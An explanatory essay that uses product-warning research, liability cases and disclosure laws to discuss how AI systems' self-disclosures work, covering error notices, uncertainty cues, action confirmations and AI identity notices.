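# Designing AI agents' self-disclosures with evidence from product warning research

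## Product warnings, AI self-disclosures and how people process them

An AI self-disclosure is a message in which an AI system, or the interface around it, tells people something about the system, such as that it is an AI and not a person, what it can do, how likely one of its answers is to be right, or what it is about to do on someone's behalf. (Psychologists also use "self-disclosure" to mean a person confiding private matters, which is a separate subject.) Many AI self-disclosures are effectively warnings. The line "AI can make mistakes" under a chat box serves much the same purpose as the warning on a bottle of bleach. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people use products and equipment, have researched for about forty years when people notice, understand, remember and obey product warnings. Experiments on warnings for AI systems are more recent, and there are far fewer of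 them.

### What warnings are for

A warning is a safety message to people at risk from a hazard. Wogalter and Laughery (2004), in *Effectiveness of consumer product warnings*, say that warnings are meant to inform people so that they can make better decisions, and to prevent injury, illness and damage, which in practice means changing what people do. A visible warning can also remind people of a danger they already know about but may not have in mind when it matters.

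Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, tested whether warning labels work as reminders. Participants installed memory in a computer, a job in which static electricity is a hazard, after longer or shorter exposure to a manual that contained the precautions. Only some of them found a warning label on the product. Compliance was higher with the label and after longer exposure to the manual, and a label that spelled out the hazard worked better than a general one. The effects of the label and the manual were additive, which fits the idea that the label is a reminder, although a label can also inform someone who only skimmed the manual.

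Reminding people matters a good deal in AI self-disclosures. Someone who has used chatbots for a year and knows they make mistakes learns nothing new from "AI can make mistakes". The line can only remind them, which is useful only if it works when an answer deserves doubt.

### The C-HIP model and a bottle of bleach

Researchers usually explain how a warning succeeds or fails with the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, which Wogalter, DeJoy and Laughery published in 1999. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a version in which a message travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. To affect the receiver's behaviour, it must then pass through attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation. The surroundings (lighting, other people, other print on the package) and the receiver's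 own traits affect the whole process.

To illustrate the stages, consider a revised label for a Clorox bleach, which the US Environmental Protection Agency accepted in September 2025 (EPA, 2025). The label has the words "DANGER: CORROSIVE", first-aid instructions and a pointer to the back panel for further precautions. These include not mixing the bleach with other household chemicals, such as toilet bowl cleaners, rust removers, acids or anything containing ammonia, because the mixture gives off hazardous gases.

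The *source* is whoever sends the message, here Clorox with a regulator behind it, and people take a warning more seriously when they find its source credible. The *channel* is the medium, here print on a bottle. *Delivery* means the message reaches the person at risk, and it can fail before the person has anything to process. For example, someone who cleans a bathroom with bleach that a flatmate has poured into an unmarked spray bottle doesn't see the label.

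*Attention switch* occurs when a person busy with something else, such as a stained shirt, looks at the warning. Designers can encourage this mainly through salience, which is how strongly a message stands out from its surroundings. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists large bold print, contrast, colour, borders and pictorial symbols among the features that increase salience. Clutter makes a warning harder to find, and on a bleach bottle the warning shares the surface with claims about whitening and stain removal. People also respond less to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Attention maintenance* is staying with the text long enough to take it in. It fails when, for example, a shopper reads "corrosive" and puts the bottle in the basket before reaching the rule about ammonia.

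At the *comprehension and memory* stage, the reader has to work out what the warning means for the products at hand, for instance that the rust remover under the sink must be kept away from the bleach, and remember it on cleaning day. The label contains all four parts that Wogalter and colleagues recommend: a signal word ("DANGER"), the hazard (a corrosive), the consequence (irreversible eye damage and skin burns) and an instruction (wear gloves and eye protection). Even so, people's knowledge can be patchy. In *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020) surveyed 502 US adults in May 2020, after a sharp rise in calls to poison centres about cleaners and disinfectants, and found gaps in several areas. Such a survey cannot distinguish people who misunderstood a label from people who never read one.

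*Beliefs and attitudes* come next. Someone who has mixed cleaners for years without harm may understand the rule but not believe that it matters. Smith reviews several studies in which people who know a product well are less inclined to read its warnings. In one, by LaRue and Cohen in 1987, 35 people rated 12 products, and familiarity correlated at −0.66 with likelihood of reading a warning. Perceived danger complicates this. In another study, people familiar with mild products such as dishwashing detergent were less likely to look for a warning on them, but the researchers found no significant link for pesticides and turpentine. Both studies relied on what people said they would do.

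*Motivation* depends on how much effort, time or lost benefit complying with a warning involves. According to English (2016), in *Using C-HIP to Understand NWS WEA Warning Response*, people comply when they think they will lose less by complying than by not complying. Wearing rubber gloves, for example, takes less effort if they are already in the cupboard than if they require a trip to the shop. The last stage is *behaviour*, which can fail even when a person is willing to comply, such as when they are told to ventilate a room that has no window.

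Any stage can be a bottleneck. Suppose that nine in ten people get through each of the six stages inside the receiver, counting behaviour, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Only about 53% of people would then comply (0.9⁶), even though no single stage looks like a failure. Fixing one stage also doesn't clear a blockage at another. For example, bigger print doesn't help when people have read the warning and think it is silly.

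However, people do not always go through the stages in order. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor's 2008 adaptation of C-HIP to computer security, cautions against reading its diagram as "a strictly linear process", since people may skip or repeat steps. In English's account, each stage has feedback loops to all the earlier ones. The bleach example contains such a loop, because the belief that the product is harmless comes late in the model but helps determine whether a person looks at the label. According to Wogalter and colleagues, a warning that is hardly noticed by someone familiar with the product can still remind them of what they know. The multiplication above is therefore unreliable, because it requires the stages to be independent. This is less of a problem when the model is used as a checklist, as Cranor uses her version. She attaches questions to each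 component (do users notice the message, do they understand it, are they capable of the right action?), and a designer can ask them in any order.

### "AI can make mistakes"

The same stages apply to the line under the chat box. Its source is the company that runs the chatbot, which also wants people to use it. Its channel is a strip of small type, and delivery fails whenever someone copies an answer out of the interface, so a colleague who receives a chatbot's paragraph by email never sees the line. Attention is an obvious weak point because the words sit in the same place on every visit, whatever the answer above them. They therefore have little salience, and users are likely to become habituated to them. In Cranor's terms, the line is a passive communication, available but easy to ignore, whereas an active one would interrupt the task.

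The four-word disclosure is quick and easy to read, but it includes only one of the four parts of a warning, the hazard. A user who understands it perfectly has still not learned which answers to doubt, what consequences a mistake might have, or what to do about it.

The message may even backfire at the beliefs stage. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) reports that some people took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, and that one respondent felt more confident in the information because the system seemed aware of its limits. The evidence is weak. The survey had 52 participants, and they rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer. The study illustrates a possible reaction but cannot show how common it is.

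Motivation is more likely to be a problem. Users want a quick answer, and checking it takes up some of the time they saved. *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* says that even experts who understand a computer warning dismiss it when they find it unimportant, and that people may pick whichever option lets them carry on working. With a disclosure under a chat box, users can carry on without even clicking.

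### Four kinds of self-disclosure, from two places

"AI can make mistakes" is a limits disclosure from the fixed interface. The table also covers the three other kinds of self-disclosure and the other source, the model's own words. An agent, mentioned in the last row, is an AI system that carries out tasks such as sending messages or making bookings. The examples are illustrative.

| Kind | What people learn from it | In the fixed interface | In the model's own words |
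|---|---|---|---|
| Identity disclosure | That they are dealing with an AI and not a human | An "AI assistant" badge in a support chat | "I'm an AI, not a member of staff." |
| Limits disclosure | What the system can do, cannot do or often gets wrong | "AI can make mistakes" | "I often get page numbers wrong in long documents." |
| Uncertainty expression | How likely one particular answer is to be right | A highlight over the doubtful words in an answer | "I think it was 1987, but I'm not certain." |
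| Action disclosure | What an agent is about to do, or has done | A box showing payee and amount before a payment | "I'll cancel Tuesday's booking, then make the new one." |

A designer writes a fixed message once, a lawyer can approve it, and every user gets the same one. A model writes new words each time. Developers can steer those words through training and instructions, but they cannot read them all in advance, and a caveat that appears in one conversation may be missing from the next. Some signals come from both the interface and the model. For example, the interface highlights a doubtful word using figures from the model.

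### Where an AI system differs from a labelled product

The comparison with bleach holds best for fixed messages. It is weaker when the model itself makes the disclosure, partly because the model can vary the timing. A label gives every reader the same message at all times, whereas a model can leave out its limits when a user asks for a poem and mention them when the same user asks about a drug dose. Wogalter and colleagues conclude that warnings work best close to the hazard in time and space, and a caveat beside a doubtful figure is close in both. However, the model can misjudge when a caveat is needed, and a user who is used to seeing caveats may take the lack of one as an assurance.

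A user can also question an AI system during the chat, by asking "are you sure?" or "where does that come from?", whereas the bleach label gives a telephone number for questions. The reply might clear up a misunderstanding that a printed label would leave in place, but it comes from the same system whose first answer was in doubt.

An AI self-disclosure is an unusual warning because the system writes it about itself. Clorox proposes the wording of its bleach label and a regulator reviews it. Under the EPA letter, that review also covers the company's website if the label refers to it. No regulator reviews a chatbot's sentence about its own reliability before the user reads it, and whatever made the model wrong about the facts may also make it wrong about its own accuracy. C-HIP separates the source of a warning from the hazard, but here they are the same, so a user who heeds the warning has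 to rely on the system to indicate when it is unreliable.

### Skepticism, verification and reliance

A person complies with the bleach label by keeping two bottles apart, but it is less clear how they would comply with "AI can make mistakes". In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on wrong answers from AI systems and distinguish three responses that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect what one decides or does, and overreliance is relying on a wrong answer.

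A traveller asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable, and it wrongly says yes. If it occurs to her that the chatbot may be wrong about the policy, she is skeptical. If she looks up the fare conditions on the airline's website, she is verifying, even if she opens the page for another kind of ticket and is reassured by it. If she buys the ticket because of the answer, she is relying on it, and because the answer is wrong, this is overreliance. She may also doubt the answer but buy the ticket anyway because the offer ends at midnight, or decide not to buy it because she vaguely distrusts chatbots, without checking anything.

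In C-HIP terms, skepticism is a belief, verification is the behaviour that a disclosure of limits is usually meant to encourage, and reliance is the outcome the designer ultimately cares about. Researchers mostly measure reliance. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all measure reliance, six measure verification and two measure skepticism. In one of the 18, researchers showed medical students the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and found that it did not change how far they followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. The students may not have noticed the warning, may have already known what it said, or may have doubted the advice but had no quick way to check it. Measuring reliance alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and larger type would help only if the students had missed the warning.

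## Deciding whether a disclosure is the right remedy and what it can achieve

When users act on a chatbot's wrong answers, a safety engineer would first ask whether the company could prevent those answers or stop them from doing harm. Adding a warning or enlarging an existing one is the easiest response, but it would come after that.

### Design, guard, then warn

Engineers rank the remedies for a hazard in a safety hierarchy. *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions* (Laughery and Wogalter, 2020) advises designers to first try to eliminate or reduce the hazard, for instance by replacing the flammable propellant in a hair spray with a nonflammable one. If that is not feasible, the next choice is a guard, which keeps people away from the hazard. A guard can be an object, such as a bed rail, or a procedure. For example, a punch press cannot crush the operator's fingers if it runs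 only when the operator presses two switches, one with each hand. Warnings come third because they are less reliable and can fail at any of the C-HIP stages.

An airline whose chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds has the same choices. It could change the design so that the chatbot shows the fare conditions word for word instead of composing its own answer. It could add a guard by having an employee approve each refund answer before the customer sees it. Or it could warn customers to check the fare conditions themselves. Blanchard and colleagues likewise separate measures that improve the answers from measures that affect what users do with them, and note that disclosure dominates the second group. The same order applies to other hazards. Training a model to flatter people less is more promising than a label about flattery, which doesn't seem to offset the flattery's effects.

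Some self-disclosures are part of a guard. When an agent shows the payee and amount and cannot pay until the user clicks, the message is a disclosure and the enforced pause is a guard. But the pause prevents a wrong payment only if the user reads the message before clicking.

A safer design can be the wrong choice if it costs too much, makes the product worse or creates a new hazard. Laughery and Wogalter give the example of car seats that recline almost flat. A passenger who lies back in a moving car loses the protection of the shoulder belt, and most people don't know this. Manufacturers could limit the angle, but they put a warning in the owner's manual instead, partly because they believe customers want the feature and partly because a tired driver can park and sleep. A guard that prevents driving while a seat is reclined would keep both benefits. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every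 medical question avoids giving wrong doses but can't tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A narrower guard could limit its answers about doses to information from a checked database.

The remedies can also be combined. A power station, for example, has a fence with a warning sign on it. Similarly, a more accurate AI system may still need to help its users avoid mistakes. In one study that Blanchard and colleagues review, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Those helped by a language model identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the same models identified them in 94.9% of cases on their own. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but much of the problem lay in how users and models communicated, which a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix.

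### What a warning does for a company's liability

Product liability law follows a similar order. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (Texas Supreme Court, 1998), Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre exploded as he was fitting it to a 16.5-inch rim. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this combination and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the same rim, so he believed the rim was 16 inches too. Someone in his position could notice, understand and believe the warning, and still think it did not apply.

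The court rejected the argument by the manufacturer, Goodrich, that a tyre is not defective if it is safe for anyone who follows the label. An expert had testified that a stronger design for the tyre's inner edge would have prevented the explosion, and Goodrich's competitors had adopted such a design by the early 1980s. The court followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". The Restatement's reasons are familiar from warning research: a warning may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to comply. Where no safer design is reasonable, adequate warnings are normally enough. The dissenting justices would have ruled for Goodrich because its warning was clear and Martinez could have followed it.

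Under recital 31 of the European Union's new product liability directive, warnings are likewise not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe (Council of the European Union). Recital 13 counts AI systems, but not information, as products (reproduced by Lexaris, a legal monitoring service). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the AI Act also sets out the engineers' order (European Commission, *Article 9*). Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls where appropriate for risks they cannot eliminate, and give information to the organisations that deploy the system.

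However, the directive does not cover purely financial losses, the kind a wrong answer about a refund usually causes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, dealt with such a loss under a different rule, negligent misrepresentation. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

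Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its site, whether from a chatbot or a fixed page, and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

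Moffatt could have checked the answer with one click, but nothing in it gave him a reason to. The decision shows that a company cannot count on correct information elsewhere to protect it. However, it does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not rule on whether a warning beside the chatbot would have changed the result. Showing the policy in the chat would have avoided the contradiction.

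### What product labels achieve

Where a warning is still needed, research on product labels gives a rough idea of how much it can do. *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels* (Argo and Main, 2004) pooled 72 results from 39 papers and found that conspicuous labels work better, but it did not compare how strongly labels affect each stage from attention to behaviour. A larger meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux, Carrillat and Senecal, 2017), made that comparison using 243 results from 66 papers. *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016) gives the details, including a total of 33,243 participants.

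The researchers separated two kinds of label. Safe-use labels give instructions for using a product safely, such as wearing gloves with a chemical. Moderation labels, such as those on cigarettes, are meant to get people to use less of the product or none at all. The table gives the average effect of each kind as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means the label made no difference to the outcome and 1 would mean it determined the outcome completely.

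| Outcome | Moderation labels (*r*) | Safe-use labels (*r*) | Credibility interval, both kinds pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 | −0.14 to 0.80 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.18 to 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.27 to 0.88 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.33 to 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.30 to 0.88 |

An *r* is easier to picture as a difference between two groups. If the groups are equal in size, the formula *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) gives the gap between their averages in standard deviations. For behaviour, the gap is about 0.37 for moderation labels (*r* = 0.18) and 0.85 for safe-use labels (*r* = 0.39). If half of all participants comply, these effects correspond to compliance of 59% in one group and 41% in the other for moderation labels, and about 70% and 30% for safe-use labels. Some studies compared a label with no label and others compared a stronger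 label with a weaker one, so these differences are not simply the gains from adding a label. For the mere presence of a label, the average across all outcomes was 0.24.

The researchers expected a warning's effect to shrink at each stage from attention to behaviour, since each stage demands more effort than the one before. They found a significant decline for moderation labels, but not for safe-use labels or for the two kinds pooled. A designer therefore can't assume that a warning will always affect behaviour less than attention. Whether it does seems to depend a great deal on what the label asks people to do.

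The effects also vary widely around these averages from study to study. A credibility interval estimates the range in which a particular study's effect might plausibly fall. All five intervals in the table include zero, so even a label similar to the average one could have no effect or make things worse. Purmehdi reports these intervals only for the two kinds of label together, so the intervals for safe-use labels alone may be narrower.

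Purmehdi suggests several reasons why safe-use labels change behaviour more than moderation labels. The danger is often immediate, such as a chemical burn, whereas a smoker may know someone who has smoked for decades and is still healthy. Someone who puts on gloves can still use the product, but someone who follows a moderation label has to give up something they want, and the label may make them feel judged. But most of the moderation labels were for tobacco and alcohol, so addiction could explain much of the difference.

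Later evidence suggests that moderation labels can be more effective on other products. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) combined randomised trials of health warnings on food, soft drinks and alcohol. Participants were 26% less likely to choose a product with a warning than the same product without one. However, all the trials took place online or in laboratories, and researchers measured choices immediately after a single exposure.

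### Which kind of label an AI disclosure resembles

"Check this dose against the leaflet" resembles a safe-use label, because the user can follow it and still benefit from the chatbot. An uncertainty expression that points to a doubtful date and an action disclosure that lets the user correct a payment also resemble safe-use labels. "Do not use this chatbot for medical advice" and a message suggesting that someone spend less time with an AI companion resemble moderation labels. "AI can make mistakes" is harder to place because it doesn't specify an action. A user could respond by checking more, using the chatbot less or doing nothing. An identity disclosure often doesn't specify an action either, so neither average predicts much about it.

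Purmehdi proposes rewriting moderation labels as safe-use labels. The label on a sugary drink, for example, could state how long a person would need to run to burn off the drink's calories. By the same logic, a legal chatbot could replace "Do not rely on this for legal advice" with "Look up each case in a court database before you cite it". The new version is more useful because it tells the user what to do, but it may not produce the larger effect seen for safe-use labels. Looking up a case takes longer than following a safe-use label to wear gloves, and the harm from skipping it is less obvious and might not appear for months.

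A company's other messages can also strengthen or weaken a warning. Warnings that also appeared in advertising had an average effect of 0.49 in the meta-analysis, though this is based on only six results. Blanchard and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that a company promoting its AI tool as reliable encourages users to treat the answers as already checked.

### Finding the weakest stage

The correlations in the table come from different sets of studies, so they don't show how many people drop out at each stage of the response to a warning. A designer needs percentages from a single group of users to work that out. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot with a disclosure asking them to check important answers. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to the people who completed the previous stage.

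| Stage | Share who get through | People left | People who check if the share rises by 10 points | People who check if the share rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the disclosure | 60% | 600 | 112 | 160 |
| Understand it | 80% | 480 | 108 | 120 |
| Think it applies to their question | 50% | 240 | 115 | 192 |
| Check the answer | 40% | 96 | 120 | 240 |

Of the 1,000 people, 96 check (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096, or 9.6%). Ten extra percentage points help most at the last stage, where the share is lowest. Going from 40% to 50% there increases the number of people who check by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% at the second stage increases it by an eighth. Even if a much larger disclosure got everyone's attention, only 160 people would check. In this example, the designer would do better to make checking easier, unless ten points are much harder to gain at that stage than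 elsewhere.

As with the earlier C-HIP calculation, the stages may not be independent. Larger type would lead 100 more people to notice the disclosure, but they may care less about errors. If only 5% of them checked, the total would rise from 96 to 101, not 112. Some of the 96 might also have checked without any disclosure, so a designer needs a comparison group to know what the disclosure added.

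The same figures show why improving the chatbot's design comes before adding a disclosure. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 people get a wrong answer, that people check right and wrong answers equally often, and that every check finds the error. The disclosure would help people catch about five errors they would otherwise miss, while halving the chatbot's error rate would prevent 25. A more specific disclosure could do better if it led people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. Blanchard and colleagues find more promising evidence for messages that describe where a system tends to fail than for general warnings, though they caution that there is little of this evidence so far.

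### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers rely far too much on disclosure, because laws requiring companies to give people information usually fail to improve decisions. Such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it. Many people don't want to study the details of a loan or a medical treatment, and some lack the reading or math skills. Each disclosure also competes with all the others for people's attention. They think simplifying the text helps less than reformers hope, because the decisions themselves are complicated.

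Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that mandated disclosure can do harm. It costs governments little and attracts little opposition, so lawmakers may choose it over a rule that would work better. Companies can also use it to defend themselves by pointing out that they told the customer. For AI systems, a required label could take the place of a safer design.

Disclosure can work even when few people read it. In *Static versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success or Failure* (2013), the legal scholar Richard Craswell distinguishes two effects of disclosure, helping customers choose among existing products and giving sellers a reason to improve them. A seller may improve a product even if only a minority of customers compare the published figures, and the improvement benefits the other customers too.

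Craswell's argument is still plausible, but restaurant hygiene grades no longer provide strong evidence that such disclosures improve health. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their inspection grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the health data and found no good evidence that the grades had caused the fall in admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions fell by similar amounts in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

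His distinction is still useful for AI. "AI can make mistakes" is true of every company's chatbot, however careful the company is, so it gives no company a reason to improve. Publishing error rates for particular tasks could give companies a reason, even if most users never looked at them.

The criticism also applies less to some disclosures than to others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's main examples include loan documents and consent forms, where people have to absorb and weigh a lot of information. Checking one figure in response to a message is much easier, and the results for safe-use labels suggest that short instructions can change behaviour. The criticism applies more to a company's long account of its model's limits on a page that few users will open.

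### When disclosure makes advice worse

Ben-Shahar and Schneider focus mostly on disclosures that people ignore. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore identified a different problem in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005): a disclosure can change the behaviour of the person who makes it. In their experiment, some participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jars more closely, advised them. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates, but some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some estimators but not others.

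Advisers with a conflict of interest gave higher figures when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were less accurate and they earned less. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to a suggestion and the estimator takes off only another $2, the estimate ends up $2 higher than it would have been without the disclosure. The researchers suggested that advisers may have felt exaggeration was more acceptable once the estimator had been warned, or may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

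This finding applies more directly to a shopping assistant that discloses its operator's commission than to the notice "AI can make mistakes", which discloses a weakness and not an incentive. After disclosing the commission, the operator might feel freer to steer users towards the products with the highest commissions, and users might not discount the recommendations enough. But the experiment involved individuals advising strangers, and a company may behave differently because it has a reputation to protect.

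Disclosure can also have the opposite effect when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the people they advised. Advisers were more likely to turn it down when they would have to disclose it. Similarly, a disclosure rule might lead a shopping assistant's operator to give up commissions if the operator could charge a subscription instead. An operator that depends on commissions couldn't do this, so its users would still need some protection beyond the notice.

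## Saying that the user is dealing with an AI

Several laws now require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, so many designers can no longer leave this out. They still have to decide how the system introduces itself, how it answers someone who asks whether it is human, and what an agent says to the people it phones or writes to on its user's behalf. These decisions depend largely on whether people could otherwise mistake the AI for a human.

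### Who may not know and who already does

*RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on 356 reports of people being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Some came from a survey of 503 UK adults, 62.6% of whom had been unsure in this way, and the rest came from Reddit threads. Customer service accounted for 277 of the reports.

In customer service, the company and the customer usually want the same thing, but the customer may not realise that an AI is answering. In a scam, the scammer profits when the victim mistakes the AI for a person. People who use AI companions know at the start that they are talking to an AI, although some may lose sight of this over time.

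A customer therefore learns something new from a notice at the start of a chat. The user of an AI companion already knows that it is an AI, and frequent notices could spoil the experience they chose, but they still need an honest answer if they later have doubts. A scammer will remove any notice from the interface, so the victim's best hope of finding out is that the model admits to being an AI when asked.

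### Disclosing at first contact

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that it is an AI. A provider can be a company that sells a chatbot under its own name, or an airline that builds one for its own customers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the duties authoritatively.

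The Commission considers it sufficient in most cases to show one prominent notice before the first exchange, though it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings such as AI companions. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant", since a human can be an assistant too.

Providers can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. The exception covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use, and a computer-controlled character in a game that clearly has only one human player. It doesn't cover a help-desk chatbot open to the public if customers may mistake its replies for a human's. Most customers know that companies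 use chatbots, but they may not know whether a particular support agent is one.

The duty covers only direct interaction. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee. But a company cannot avoid disclosure merely because an employee could step in.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve laws on companion chatbots. All twelve require providers to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI. Some require this at the start of an interaction, while others require repeated or permanent notices in long conversations. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes, which include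 most customer service chatbots.

California has filled that gap for large companies with Assembly Bill 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer a customer service chatbot to people in California, according to *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026). These businesses may not present the chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person would mistake it for one, they must also disclose that it is artificial, in the same medium as the conversation. Customers cannot sue under the law, but public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

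The California law also gives customers a way to act on the disclosure. When a customer asks for a human, the company must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Many identity disclosures don't specify an action, but they can include one that takes little effort, as in "You're chatting with an AI. Type 'agent' to reach a person."

EU law requires a notice unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, whereas California requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled. Suppose a shop's chatbot has a human first name and a cartoon robot as its picture. A Californian court might decide that no reasonable customer would take it for a person, while an EU regulator might find that some doubt remained. A company that serves both markets can avoid the question by always showing a notice.

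### What disclosure costs

Companies have had a commercial reason not to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu reported a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople. When chatbots disclosed their identity before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers were curt with them and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

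In the same year, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that disclosure reduced cooperation. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Participants stayed biased against bots even after the bots had cooperated with them for some time.

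Both experiments took place before most people had had a real conversation with a machine. Luo and colleagues found that the loss of sales was smaller among customers who had experience with AI, and such experience is now common. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, cites a survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots. The loss may therefore be smaller today, but the 2019 data cannot show by how much.

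Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the situation. In *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt found that disclosure reduced customers' trust, and with it their willingness to stay with the company, when the service was important to them. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure made customers more willing to stay, perhaps because they were less inclined to blame the company's staff. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied emotional support and found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they knew a message came from an AI.

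Some of these losses count less against disclosure than others. A customer who turns down a loan because the caller is a machine has acted on information that mattered to them. The company loses a sale, but the customer may be no worse off. The size of the drop in the 2019 sales experiment is therefore also evidence for disclosure, because it shows how much customers cared about what the company had withheld. An older California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something, according to the summary in Legilist's *AB 1609*.

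The loss of cooperation is harder to dismiss, because both players can end up worse off. A lonely person can also lose out by rejecting a message that would have comforted them had it not been labeled as AI. But hiding the AI to keep these benefits means deciding for people that they are better off not knowing. They may also confide things they would tell only a human, and feel betrayed if they find out. A designer can instead try to reduce the bias against AI, for example by having the chatbot show early that it has found the customer's order. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but the EU requires disclosure by the first contact.

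The Commission also expects disclosure to protect people from relying too much on AI, although a "This chatbot is AI" banner does not seem to change how much people follow a chatbot's advice. People's right to know who or what they are dealing with is a stronger reason for disclosure. By that reasoning, disclosure helps most when people may mistake an AI for a person. If they already know it is an AI, a notice adds little, and even a small drawback, such as interrupting a game, can justify leaving it out.

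### Answering a sincere question

A notice at the start isn't always enough. A caller may talk over the greeting, and someone who has used a companion app for months may begin to wonder whether a human has taken over. Under the EU guidelines, a system must also say that it is an AI when someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests the person is likely to be confused. Among the state companion laws, Tobey and colleagues single out Washington's, which requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human. Several other states apply this rule only to minors.

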